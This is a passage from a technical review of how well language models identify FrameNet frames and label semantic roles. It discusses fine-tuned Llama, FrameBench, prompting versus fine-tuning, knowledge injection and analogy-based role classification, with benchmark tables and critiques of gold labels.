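| Frame name only | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Name and frame definition | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| Name and lexical unit definition | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| Name and both definitions | 81.7% | 82.8% |

The frame names alone were nearly enough for Llama to choose the right frame. Most of them are ordinary English words, so Llama didn't need to know FrameNet to use them. In a sentence about Syria asking other countries for proposals, the candidates for *country* were Political_locales and Locale_by_use, and the sentence is clearly about states rather than countryside. Two other models of the same size, Qwen-3-8B and Ministral-8B, scored 83.7% and 82.1% at best, so the result is not unique to Llama.

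Some low scores probably had little to do with the model's ability to identify meaning. When Llama had to write the frame's name instead of a letter, and the prompt gave only frame names and no examples, its accuracy was 59.9%, worse than random guessing. Adding five examples raised it to 79.1%. Five examples can hardly have taught Llama more than a thousand frames, so most of the gain probably came from showing it the expected answer format.

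Chundru and colleagues also tested whether a model could write its own definition of each frame from the name alone. They then hid the names and had Llama choose among the definitions.

| Who wrote the definitions | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| FrameNet's editors | 78.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 75.4% |

Llama did as well with frame definitions written by GPT-4o or DeepSeek as it did with FrameNet's own. It scored three to four points lower with definitions it wrote itself, and the drop was about twice as large on ambiguous targets. Some of Llama's definitions were wrong. For example, FrameNet's Measure_mass frame is for nouns such as *kilo* and *pound*, but Llama defined it as the process of weighing something.

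Chundru and colleagues conclude that language models encode knowledge of frames. Their result shows that GPT-4o can turn a label like Commerce_buy into a usable description of buying. But the label already contains most of that description, and FrameNet's definitions may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The test is also weak evidence about argument structure. The models were instructed to mention participants only where necessary, and Llama could often choose the right definition from the topic alone. FrameNet's entry for Commerce_buy gives the typical pattern of *buy*, in which the Buyer buys Goods from the Seller for Money, whereas Llama's version mentions a buyer and a seller but not where either appears in a sentence.

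### Informal posts and physical objects

Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on YAGS, the collection of posts from Yahoo! Answers, from 65.4% to 80.7%. FIDO's accuracy was 70.5%. The posts are very different from FrameNet's texts, many of which are reports on weapons programmes, so Llama's gain means that it learned something general about how annotators assign frames, beyond the habits of those texts. Its lead over FIDO is harder to interpret, because Chundru and colleagues do not explain which candidates they offered Llama when FrameNet's lexicon did not cover a target.

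Their other check, Artifacts, lists 938 physical objects with dictionary definitions instead of sentences, and the model chooses the frame for what each object is typically used for. One item is *abacus* in its architectural sense, a slab on top of a column that helps hold up the beam above. The model can choose from 42 frames, including Supporting and Containing, or answer "none of above". Fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 25.6% to 49.6%; random guessing would score about 2%.

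This task is quite different from how FrameNet's annotators identify frames. They decide which frame a word evokes in a sentence, and the name of a tool need not evoke the activity people use it for. The score mostly reflects Llama's knowledge of objects and its ability to choose from a list of 43 options. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions may have improved that ability.

### Mistakes that two systems share

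Fine-tuned Llama and FIDO fail on many of the same sentences. Llama made 538 mistakes and FIDO made 519, including 320 on the same targets. If their mistakes were unrelated, the overlap would be about 80. On 296 of the 320, they also chose the same wrong frame. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because when a word has only two candidate frames, two systems that are both wrong must choose the same one.

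The examples that Chundru and colleagues print suggest that some gold labels are debatable. In a sentence about Syria, scientists *began experiments to extract uranium from its vast phosphoric rock reserves*. The candidates for *extract* were Mining and Removing. The annotators chose one and both systems chose the other, but getting uranium out of rock is both mining and removing. Another sentence asks which city John's laptop is in, and the candidates for *city* were Locale_by_use and Political_locales. The question doesn't depend on whether a city is a kind of settlement or a unit of government.

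In other cases none of the candidate frames fits well. The candidates for *fall* in *falling back into recession* are being conquered, moving downwards and decreasing. The phrase describes entering a bad state, as in *falling into debt*, although an economy that falls into recession does also shrink.

If all 296 shared answers were acceptable, Llama's accuracy would be 96.4%. The true figure is certainly lower, since both systems trained on the same texts and could have learned the same errors. Chundru and colleagues do not estimate how many of the 296 labels are doubtful.

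### Asking about the situation instead of the frame

*FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tests models without showing them the names or definitions of FrameNet's frames. It uses pairs of sentences such as *He left the bank after talking with a friend* and *He left the bank at the age of sixty*. Readers take the second sentence to mean that he had worked at the bank, although it mentions no job. The model answers a plain-English question about this kind of difference, such as which sentences describe somebody quitting a job. It can choose sentence A, sentence B, both or neither.

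For each item, Yano and Sasano gave GPT-5 a verb that can evoke two frames, along with FrameNet's definitions, core elements and example sentences for both. GPT-5 then wrote a question whose answer is yes for only one of the frames, and a base pair of sentences, one per frame, with wording as similar as possible. It also wrote an extended pair, in which the sentences could differ more freely.

Three native speakers checked every item by answering the question and judging whether the sentences sounded natural. They also saw pairs in which both sentences or neither fitted the question, so that they wouldn't learn to expect exactly one right answer. The test given to models includes only pairs with one right answer. Yano and Sasano kept an item if at least two of the three speakers gave the intended answer and at least two accepted the wording, which left 599 of the 731 English items.

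They built the Japanese version in the same way from Japanese FrameNet, which is much smaller. Japanese FrameNet had only 335 suitable pairs of frames, so GPT-5 wrote two items for each pair. GPT-5's Japanese was less natural than its English, and one of the authors, a native speaker, revised the sentences by hand. The final Japanese set has 500 items.

Yano and Sasano showed each pair in both orders and with five wordings of the instructions. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% and GPT-5 scored 99.1%, compared with 96.3% for the human annotators. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download, both scored 98.6%. Smaller models did much worse, as the Qwen3.5 family shows. "With reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

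| Qwen3.5 model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, right sentence first | Without reasoning, right sentence second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 33.3% | 47.6% | 52.9% | 42.4% |
| 2B | 80.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% | 42.6% |
| 4B | 95.5% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 71.4% |
| 9B | 97.3% | 85.8% | 91.9% | 79.7% |
| 27B | 98.6% | 96.1% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Reasoning helped every model size except the smallest, and it helped the 2B model most. It also removed most of the effect of sentence order. Without reasoning, the 4B model was 19 points more accurate when the right sentence came first than when the same two sentences were reversed. With reasoning, the gap was 1.4 points. A model whose answer changes with the order is not choosing by meaning alone, so the scores of the small models without reasoning probably overstate how well they distinguish the sentences' meanings.

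Similar wording had a modest effect. Every model did worse on the base pairs than on the extended pairs, but the largest gap was 4.2 points. Better models also made different kinds of mistakes. Those that scored above 85% rarely picked only the wrong sentence and usually erred by selecting both.

In Japanese, Gemma 4 31B scored highest at 99.1%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 97.5% and GPT-5 at 96.3%. Humans scored 94.9%. Switching to Japanese lowered weaker models' scores far more than human scores. Qwen3.5-2B with reasoning, for example, fell from 80.3% to 60.7%. Extra training on Japanese didn't help. Qwen3 Swallow 32B, which had such training, has more knowledge of Japanese culture than the ordinary Qwen3-32B but scored slightly lower on FrameBench, at 93.2% compared with 93.9%.

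### The human score and the author of the items

The comparison with people is weaker than it appears, because the human score is probably too high. Yano and Sasano warn that the score comes from the same annotators whose answers decided which items to keep. For every item kept, at least two of the three answers were the intended one, so a new group of people might do worse.

That would make the models' lead larger, but the lead doesn't mean much because the correct answer to each item is the one GPT-5 assigned. If only one of the three annotators disagreed with GPT-5, the item stayed and the disagreement counted as a human mistake. Some of these disagreements were surely slips, but others may have been reasonable alternative readings of the sentence.

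GPT-5 might also have had an advantage on questions it wrote. To check this, Yano and Sasano had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 100 more English items from the same verbs and frames. Gemini scored 100% on its own items and GPT-5 scored 97.9%. Models tended to do slightly better on items from their own family, but the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.986 between the two sets. The order of the top two models is therefore not meaningful, but the differences between large and small models are real.

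The check is limited because people did not validate the 100 extra items and language models wrote both sets. If models write sentences that are clearer than people's, or that are easy for other models, changing the author from GPT-5 to Gemini would not reveal it.

### Lower scores on FrameNet's own sentences

Yano and Sasano also gave the same models a frame identification test. They took 200 verbs from FrameBench, each with two of its frames, and one real sentence for each frame from FrameNet. The prompt included the names and definitions of both frames and three worked examples, and the model could also answer that neither frame applied. The scores below are for models with reasoning.

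| Model | FrameBench, English | Frame identification, English | FrameBench, Japanese | Frame identification, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 84.0% | 96.3% | 78.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.6% | 82.0% | 99.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 94.5% | 80.8% | 92.2% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.6% | 80.8% | 97.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.5% | 81.0% | 89.9% | 71.0% |
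| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3% | 68.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-5 drops 15 points and Gemini almost 17, although the verbs are the same and the definitions are in the prompt.

The models may score low because they don't know FrameNet's conventions. A frame's definition doesn't always make clear where that frame ends and the next begins, and annotators learn this from practice. Llama's improvement after fine-tuning fits this explanation. But COFFTEA and fine-tuned Llama trained on thousands of FrameNet's labels and still got only about 85% of ambiguous targets right, close to GPT-5's score after three examples. The two tests use different sentences and numbers of candidates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something besides unfamiliarity with the conventions is keeping the scores down.

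Doubtful gold labels could stop scores from rising with model size, because when two frames fit a sentence equally well, even a better model has no way to predict which one the annotator picked. The results roughly fit this pattern. Gemma 4 E4B is a fraction of the size of Gemma 4 31B, yet it comes within about a point of it on frame identification in English and beats it in Japanese. With 400 English sentences, chance could easily shift a score by four points, so the exact order proves little. FrameBench, however, clearly separates the same two models in both languages. Human agreement on the frame was 88% in the project outside Berkeley, not far above GPT-5's 84%.

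Choosing the right WordNet sense for a word is a close parallel to identifying the frame it evokes. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a test of this task in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. For years the best systems scored between 79% and 83%, and researchers assumed that the systems were at fault. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review the suspicious items. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no clear answer, and the best models scored about 95% on the corrected test. The lexicographers often disagreed on the hard items (kappa 0.54). Merging fine-grained senses into broader ones raised both human agreement and model scores.

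Philippov and colleagues also used language models to correct the labels in an older training corpus, then retrained existing systems on it without changing their design. The systems improved by several points on test sets with the original labels, which is good evidence that the old training labels contained errors. FrameNet's frames differ from WordNet's senses, and nobody has published a similar review of FrameNet's test set. But the mistakes that Llama and FIDO share look much like the items that Philippov and colleagues corrected.

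The remaining explanation is that FrameBench is easier. Its questions state the difference between the frames in everyday words, and GPT-5 wrote each sentence to clearly fit one frame. FrameNet's sentences come from real texts whose writers had no such aim. The human check can't explain much of the gap. It removed 132 English items, 89 of them only for unnatural wording and 43 because fewer than two annotators gave the intended answer. Keeping those 43 would have lowered GPT-5's score by only about six points, even if it had got them all wrong.

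Most of the gap probably comes from clearer sentences and debatable labels, and some from unfamiliar conventions. The design of the frame identification test may also contribute, because "neither frame" is never the right answer, so a model that chooses it when both definitions fit poorly loses a point. Two experiments that Yano and Sasano did not run would help to separate these causes: asking people to label the same 400 sentences, and writing FrameBench-style questions about FrameNet's own sentences.

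GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the two highest scores on the English FrameBench, and both had stronger successors by the end of 2026. FrameBench could not show much improvement in those successors, because the top score is already less than one point below the maximum.

### Grazing a wall and grazing a knee

The hardest items in FrameBench are more informative than the averages. One tells the model to select all sentences where the speaker gets hurt:

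- A: *Rounding the corner too fast, I grazed the wall with my knee.*
- B: *Rounding the corner too fast, I grazed my knee on the wall.*

The intended answer is B alone. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the largest open models in this comparison, each selected both A and B. Of the eight models whose answers Yano and Sasano list, only Gemma 4 E4B got it right.

Both sentences have the same verb and participants and could describe the same accident. They differ only in argument structure. In A, the wall is the object and the knee is in a phrase with *with*. This is the pattern of the Impact frame, in which an Impactor (the knee) makes "sudden, forcible contact" with an Impactee (the wall), according to FrameNet's definition as reproduced in PreMOn's *Impact*. In B, the knee is the object and the wall is in a phrase with *on*. This is a frame of bodily injury, and the knee is the injured body part.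 The pattern is the same as in *I broke my arm in the accident*, an example in Framester's *Containing_event*.

A test of dictionary senses might miss this distinction. The University of Colorado's entry for *graze* has a single sense for scraping against something, and links that sense to two FrameNet frames, one for impact and one for bodily harm. A model could therefore pick the right sense for both sentences without identifying which one describes an injury.

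The models were wrong to select both sentences, but the mistake is understandable. Somebody who runs round a corner and scrapes a wall with a bare knee probably does get hurt, so sentence A makes an injury likely without stating one. A speaker can say *I grazed the wall with my knee, but my kneepad took the blow*, whereas *I grazed my knee on the wall, but my kneepad took the blow* sounds contradictory. The models may have failed to represent the difference in grammar, or they may have represented it and still answered on the basis of what usually happens to knees. Their answer fits either explanation, but a version about a car would help to tell them apart. Scraping a wall with a bumper hurts nobody, and neither does scraping a bumper on a wall, so a question about which sentence presents the bumper as damaged would rely less on information about pain.

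A similar item uses *christen*. The task is to pick out where somebody carries out a ceremonial rite, and the sentences are *They christened their new boat the Sea Breeze at the pier* and *They christened their new boat with a bottle of champagne at the pier*. Only the second is the intended answer, but the largest open models again selected both. This error is more understandable, since people often name a boat at a ceremony.

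These results come from single items and one wording of the instructions, and a model that guesses among four answers will sometimes be right. Only Qwen3.5-0.8B, which scored 33% overall, got *christen* right. Most FrameBench items probably contain more clues than these. For example, all eight models could tell playing Romeo and Juliet from playing tennis, because the words after the verb identify the frame whatever their grammatical role. Yano and Sasano do not report a separate score for items like *graze*, in which the participants stay the same and only their grammatical positions change.

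## Can language models find and label the arguments?

Language models given only a prompt are much worse at labelling arguments than at choosing frames. After fine-tuning on FrameNet's sentences, the best of them outperform every earlier system trained on the same texts. Devasier and colleagues found both results by testing models from 2024 and early 2025, and gave them the gold frames.

The prompt defined the frame and each of its elements and included worked examples from FrameNet, on average about five for the frame and five more for its elements. The fine-tuned models got the definitions but not the examples. The table gives F1 scores for exact matches.

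| Model | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 40.1% | 76.2% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 45.1% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 49.8% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | Not tested |

Qwen 2.5-72B improved by almost four points on the best earlier system trained only on the full texts, which had an F1 of 75.5%. KAF-SPA had already reached a higher F1, 81.3%, by training on exemplar sentences as well.

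The fine-tuned scores are weak evidence about what a model had learned from ordinary text. After fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5-0.5B reached 69.9%, more than ten points above GPT-4o, which was only prompted. Such a small model is very unlikely to understand sentences better than GPT-4o, but it had trained on 34,219 labelled arguments, while GPT-4o was given about ten examples with each question. The 72B model has 144 times as many weights as the 0.5B model but scored less than ten points higher after the same training.

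The prompted scores have the opposite weakness. They are low partly because the models lacked information about how FrameNet's annotators work. The effects of answer format and of small amounts of training show how much this lowered the scores.

### Answer formats and surplus labels

Devasier and colleagues tested four answer formats. In one, the model copied the sentence and enclosed each argument in XML tags naming its element. In another, it wrote a plain list in Markdown, a simple text format. The other two used JSON, a standard format for pairing names with values. One version listed only the elements present in the sentence, and the other listed every element of the frame and left the absent ones blank.

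| Answer format | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5-7B | Qwen 2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with XML tags | 34.2% | 29.5% | 42.9% |
| Markdown list | 44.8% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| JSON, every element | 44.0% | 37.6% | 47.3% |
| JSON, only elements present | 47.1% | 40.1% | 49.8% |

GPT-4o-mini scored 13 points higher when it answered in JSON instead of XML for the same sentences and roles. Few of its answers were malformed, so broken formatting does not explain the gap. Devasier and colleagues think that placing tags inside a sentence is harder than listing phrases, and they also take the low XML scores as a hint that the models had not trained on FrameNet's own XML files. The wording of the instructions had a larger effect. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 47.1% to 22.5% when it used instructions written by GPT-4o, mostly because it invented frame elements.

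The prompted models also labelled too much. GPT-4o found 64.2% of the gold arguments, but only 55.0% of its answers were right. With the JSON format that lists every element, GPT-4o-mini found more of the gold arguments but also gave more wrong answers, as would be expected if models tend to fill in blank fields.

A little fine-tuning corrected this quickly. Devasier and colleagues trained Phi-4 on increasing shares of the data:

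| Share of the training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 39.0% | 53.4% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 55.1% | 47.1% | 50.8% |
| 5% | 65.2% | 59.0% | 61.9% |
| 10% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 68.8% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| 100% | 79.3% | 77.7% | 78.5% |

One per cent of the training data is about 190 targets, far too few to cover FrameNet's thousand frames. Training on it still raised Phi-4's precision by 16 points, but recall fell by six, so the model apparently learned first to leave elements out. With 5% of the data, Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o did with prompting.

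Another experiment supports this reading. GPT-4o-mini was trained on up to five examples per frame, about 15% of the data. Its F1 was 69.6% with randomly chosen examples but only 64.9% with examples chosen to have as many labelled elements as possible, because it then labelled too many phrases. Such examples are misleading as training material because they don't show how often speakers leave participants out.

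Much of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning therefore comes from learning what annotators mark and skip. Some of it may come from phrase boundaries, such as whether the Recipient is *Goodwill* or *to Goodwill*. Devasier and colleagues give no credit for partial matches, so their scores don't show how many of GPT-4o's errors were boundary errors.

They also looked for other benchmarks that predict success at the task. After they controlled for model size, success correlated most strongly (0.84) with MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. It correlated negatively (−0.62) with IFEval, a test of following instructions. Consistent with this, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5-7B scored about six points lower after fine-tuning than the base version. The correlations come from a small number of models, mostly from two families, so they may not hold for others.

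### Unfamiliar frames, roles and languages

Fine-tuned Phi-4 did more than memorise FrameNet's frames, since its F1 was 70.8% on frames absent from its training data, compared with 78.5% on the whole test set. But it scored only 51.5% on frame elements it had never seen in training.

Devasier and colleagues attribute the difference to shared element names. Many frames have elements such as Agent, Time and Place, so even a new frame usually has some familiar roles. Elements that never occur in the training texts tend to be specialised, with few similar elements. Phi-4 therefore generalised best where FrameNet's labels are least specific to their frames, as with Agent, which is close to one of Fillmore's deep cases. The prompt defined each unseen element, but Phi-4 could not make full use of the definitions. Rare elements may also be harder for people to label, but there is no human score for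 comparison.

Phi-4 did worse on YAGS, the collection of informal posts, with an F1 of 53.3%. GPT-4o, when prompted, scored 38.7%. SEMAFOR, a much older parser, scored higher than both at 57.0%, but Devasier and colleagues took that figure from Hartmann's 2017 study, so the scoring may have differed.

Some of the YAGS labels are also faulty. In a post about people *in need of a savior*, one gold argument of *need* begins with *at*, the last two letters of *that*, so a model that copies whole words could never match it. In *how do u get rid of or cover up razor burn*, the annotators labelled only *u*, as the Entity. Devasier and colleagues would also label the words after *get* as the Final_quality. They often preferred Phi-4's answer to the annotators', but they looked at too few cases to show how much of the low score comes from bad labels.

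Fine-tuning also worked in Chinese. Frames in Chinese FrameNet 2.1 have 43 elements on average, which gives a model many more labels to choose from. GPT-4o scored 51.2% with examples in its prompt, while a system based on BERT scored 56.2%. Qwen 2.5-7B reached 65.2% after training on Chinese sentences and 66.6% after training on Chinese and English together, but the combined training lowered its English score from 76.2% to 74.1%. All the instructions were in English, and Devasier and colleagues did not test whether Chinese ones would work better.

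### From the arguments back to the frame

In these tests, the model already had the correct frame. Devasier and colleagues also tried the reverse, using the arguments to find the frame. For each frame that a word can evoke, they asked Phi-4 to label the arguments as if that frame were correct. If Phi-4 found any arguments, they counted the frame as present. If it found arguments for several frames, they picked one of those frames at random.

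At first this failed, with 26.2% accuracy on ambiguous targets. Phi-4 had trained only on correct frames, so it had learned to find arguments for whatever frame it was given. After the researchers also trained it on wrong frames, with an empty answer as the right response, its accuracy rose to 86.2%, compared with COFFTEA's 85.0%.

A gain of 1.2 points is about 40 targets, so it is not decisive. But the method differs from others in checking whether the sentence supplies participants for each frame, which is close to the theory's account of how a hearer tells *grazed the wall* from *grazed my knee*. Its obvious weakness is that some targets have no arguments in the sentence, and an empty answer is then correct even for the right frame.

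Its accuracy on all targets was 89.4%, below COFFTEA's 92.6%. This is puzzling because about half of all targets have only one candidate frame, and if the program assigned that frame to them, its overall accuracy should be about 93%. Devasier and colleagues do not explain the shortfall.

### More examples for fewer frames

Garat and colleagues reached much higher scores without fine-tuning, but on an easier task. Their software builds each prompt from FrameNet by filling a template with definitions of the frames and elements, followed by annotated sentences. They used the same six frames about violence as in their frame identification test and counted only the core elements.

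Garat and colleagues tested on 100 exemplar sentences, whereas Devasier and colleagues used 1,247 sentences of running text. Garat and colleagues' prompts could also include up to 150 worked examples, all from those six frames. Both teams required exact phrases, but the other differences make a direct comparison impossible, as Garat and colleagues acknowledge.

| Model | Task instructions only | With definitions | With definitions and the best number of examples |
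|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.9% | 39.3% | 67.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22.2% | 32.4% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.0% | 44.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 39.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 35.0% | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 41.3% | 48.3% | 77.4% |

These are F1 scores with gold frames. GPT-4o scored 15 points higher here than in the test by Devasier and colleagues, probably because it had fewer roles to choose from and was given more relevant examples. Nobody has tested how much each difference contributed.

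The effect of examples within this experiment is easier to interpret. Adding examples to the definitions raised every model's score by 28 to 37 points. The definitions of Killer and Victim are simple, and a model that can summarise a news story about a murder can presumably tell which is which, so the examples mostly show how annotators apply the definitions, including how much of a phrase to mark.

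Even FrameNet's annotators are inconsistent about how much of a phrase to label. In one sentence, rebels kill a president, and the Killer label includes the clause *whom the Americans did not try to stop*. In another, somebody kills *the man he tricked into helping him*, and the Victim label covers only *the man*. Claude Sonnet lost a point for omitting *who* from *A professional assassin who climbed the walls*, although it had identified the right person. Mistakes like these lower the score even though they don't show any confusion about who killed whom.

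The models labelled some roles better than others. In a separate experiment on the Killing frame alone, the best F1 was 83.3% for the Victim, 71.4% for the Killer, 68.1% for the Cause, and 50.0% for Means and Instrument. The frame separates Killer from Cause, a distinction that a general Agent role would blur, and the models made it only moderately well. Some of these scores are based on very few arguments, and missing gold labels also affect them. For example, Claude Sonnet labelled a Means in a sentence where killers bash a boy with a blunt instrument, but the annotators had not labelled one.

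When the models used the frames they had identified themselves, DeepSeek Reasoner's score fell only from 77.4% to 74.9%. Claude Haiku's fell from 68.9% to 53.5%, although it had found more than 90% of the frames and targets. One error in identifying frames can cause several errors in labeling arguments, since a model that marks a killing where the text has none will usually then look for a killer and a victim.

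### Teaching the definitions

If the models don't know FrameNet's frames, one remedy is to teach the frames directly. Rai, Croce and Basili (2025), in *Injecting Frame Semantics into Large Language Models via Prompt-Based Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3.1-8B on questions and answers about what each of 50 frames means, which roles it has and which words evoke it. None of the questions contained a labelled sentence.

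The researchers then tested the model on 468 annotated targets from 38 of those frames. It received no worked examples.

| What counts as correct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right role, any phrase | 14% | 60% |
| Right role, at least 25% overlap with the gold phrase | 10% | 41% |
| Right role, at least 75% overlap | 7% | 25% |

For *Has China provided Iran with decontamination materials?*, the original Llama labelled China as the Supplier but Iran as a Location. The trained model labelled Iran as the Recipient and *materials* as the Theme, the thing supplied. The gold Theme is *with decontamination materials*, so the trained model's answer is not an exact match, even though it identifies the right thing.

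The training contained no labelled sentences, so it cannot have taught Llama directly that the object of *provide* may be a Recipient. Llama must have combined the new definitions with what it already knew about sentences. This suggests that it had lacked the names and definitions of the roles more than the ability to recognise participants. However, the most generous score ignores which phrase the model assigns to each role. A model that has learned that Supply involves a Supplier, a Recipient and a Theme can get credit for naming all three without locating any of them, and Rai and colleagues report that Llama often named roles without giving a phrase. The rise from 7% to 25% is better evidence of argument labelling, but it is much smaller than the rise in the most generous score.

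The trained model also added roles that were not in the sentence. In a sentence about Mycenaeans who came *to conquer, not to trade*, it listed a Theme and a Recipient that the annotators had not marked. Like the prompted models, it had learned which participants a situation involves, but it did not limit its labels to those the writer had mentioned.

Rai and colleagues used ten frames outside the training set to check for memorisation. F1 on yes-or-no questions about these frames rose from 52% to 87% after training, so the training also helped with new frames. But they tested argument labelling only on frames from the training set. The multiple-choice questions are less reliable. One sample question offers Supplier, Recipient, Location and Theme as possible roles in the Supply frame. Three of these are right, but only Theme counts as correct.

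In a second study, *Frame-Semantic Knowledge Injection for Event-Level Inference in LLMs*, Rai, Croce and Basili (2026) extended the method to all of FrameNet. They generated more than 491,000 questions and answers, which also covered relations between frames, such as Killing causing Death. They write that this training used no data with marked phrases, but their list of tasks includes almost 39,000 items based on example sentences with labelled roles. The study is therefore not a clean test of learning from definitions alone.

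Llama's F1 for exact roles and phrases rose from 11% to 20%, and for roles alone from 17% to 34%. Its prompt named the frame but did not list the frame's elements, so FrameNet's names for them had to come from the model's training. Devasier and colleagues put the definitions and a few examples in the prompt, and a Llama model of the same size reached 24.9% before fine-tuning and 72.4% after fine-tuning on labelled sentences. The tests differ in detail, but the gap is large enough to suggest that memorised definitions are much less useful than training on annotated text.

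### From roles to inferences

The 2026 study also tested whether training on frames helps a model draw conclusions about events. In natural language inference, a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment if the second must be true given the first, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For example, *John drowned Martha* entails *Martha died*, and FrameNet records the link between the two sentences' frames.

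With a few examples in the prompt, accuracy on CONFER, a set of about 2,300 items on conditionals and on what sentences take for granted, probably rose by about four points, from about 71% to 75%. Rai and colleagues give the starting accuracy as 39%, but they took that figure from the earlier paper that introduced CONFER, which used ten examples where they used seven. Their own breakdown by label gives the original Llama 45% on entailment, 91% on contradiction and 73% on neutral items. Those scores can't average as low as 39%, and they work out at about 71% overall.

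A gain of that size fits the other results. On part of SNLI, a large collection of inference items based on descriptions of everyday scenes, accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. On 20,000 SNLI items chosen without regard to FrameNet's vocabulary, it rose from 74% to 76%. Without examples in the prompt, the gains were two percentage points on SNLI and three on CONFER.

The trained Llama also gave definite answers (entailment or contradiction) more often. On SNLI with examples, its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% on entailment and from 70% to 80% on contradiction, but fell from 82% to 68% on neutral items. Part of the gains may therefore come from a bias toward definite answers rather than better understanding of events. For instance, the model wrongly inferred that Stephen has a five-year-old sibling from a sentence that began *If Stephen has siblings*. FrameNet describes who takes part in an event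 and what follows from it, but its frames contain little about whether the event took place.

Some corrections look like the intended effect of the training. Before training, Llama often judged that children acting in a play might also be playing string instruments. The trained model treated the two senses of *play* as incompatible. Other corrections need no frames, such as inferring *People are looking at sculptures* from a sentence about a man and a woman looking at sculptures. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test which parts of the training helped. They also did not train a comparison model on as many questions about something else, so the gain may have come partly from extra practice at answering questions.

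Llama therefore seems to have already had most of the knowledge of events that these inferences require. Learning FrameNet changed its role labels far more than its conclusions, as we would expect if it mainly lacked knowledge of FrameNet.

### Labelling by comparison

*FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy* also avoids depending on role names, by testing only whether two phrases play the same role. One of its examples pairs *Decomposed leaves provide a fertilizer for the trees* with a sentence about lentils furnishing humans with proteins. Both verbs evoke the Supply frame, and the leaves and the lentils are the suppliers, although out of context leaves don't seem to relate to trees as lentils do to humans. *Provide* is therefore to *decomposed leaves* as *furnish* is to *lentils*. Pairing *decomposed leaves* with *humans* would make a false analogy, because the humans are recipients.

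BERT turns the two targets and the two phrases into lists of numbers, and a small network with about 800,000 weights learns to predict whether the roles match. Training on six million comparisons, half of them true analogies, took about seven minutes. The network was right on 89.4% of new comparisons.

To label a phrase, the program compares it with seven annotated examples of each role in the frame and picks the role with the most matches. Given gold frames and gold phrases, it picked the right role for 79.3% of arguments. This score is not comparable with the F1 scores above, because the program did not have to find the phrases or decide which roles were absent.

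A similar network trained to name the role directly was right only 20.6% of the time, but it was a weak baseline because it seems to have chosen from all of FrameNet's role names, while the analogy method considered only those in the given frame. In 2002, Gildea and Jurafsky reported 80.4% accuracy in labeling roles on a different, older set of FrameNet sentences. Replacing the role classifier in two existing parsers with the analogy method raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 48.95% to 49.81% and from 58.46% to 59.35%.

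The network never receives the name of a role, but its training still depends on FrameNet's labels, because they determine which analogies are true. This design lets it use a new role without retraining, provided there are annotated examples to compare. The evidence for this is limited. Accuracy fell by about seven points for roles missing from the development set, which the researchers used to adjust the network's design, but those roles could still have appeared in the training data.

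The 79.3% result is also weaker evidence about argument structure than it might seem. As the paper describes the method, BERT encodes the target and the phrase as separate texts, without the rest of the sentence. If so, it gets the same input for Kim in *Kim killed Sascha* and *Sascha killed Kim*. It would have to rely on what usually fills a role and on clues inside the phrase, such as the preposition in *by rebels*. These clues are often enough in real text, because suppliers, for example, seldom resemble the things they supply. They fail when either participant could fill either role, which is when knowing the grammar matters most.

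### Newer models and missing participants

Nobody has published FrameNet argument-labelling scores for the leading models of 2026, or for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yano and Sasano tested those two on FrameBench but chose not to ask for role labels, partly because inconsistent answer formats make such tests hard to score. Devasier and colleagues expected models trained to reason before answering to do significantly better than the ones they tested. The closest evidence for this is DeepSeek Reasoner's five-point lead over DeepSeek Chat on the violence frames, but it comes from only 100 sentences.

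Recent work still relies on specialised parsers. In *The Multilingual FrameNet Corpus*, Fiumanò, Lazzari and colleagues (2026) combined annotated texts in ten languages and trained parsers on them, using older multilingual models rather than current chatbots. The parsers had to find the targets and frames as well as the arguments. On Swedish, a parser trained only on English had an F1 of 7% for arguments. Adding the other languages except Swedish raised it to 20%, and adding Swedish raised it to 35%. These scores include partial credit, so even 35% is low. Swedish was the hardest of the ten languages, perhaps because its annotations use so many frames.

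There is also no published test of whether language models can identify FrameNet's null instantiations, the core elements that a sentence leaves out but a hearer understands. The JSON format that lists every element comes close, since the model has to leave the absent ones blank. But it leaves the same blank for a participant that must exist, such as the Offender when Lowry retaliates, and for a detail that nobody had in mind, such as the Manner. A model could therefore fill in the form perfectly without distinguishing the two.

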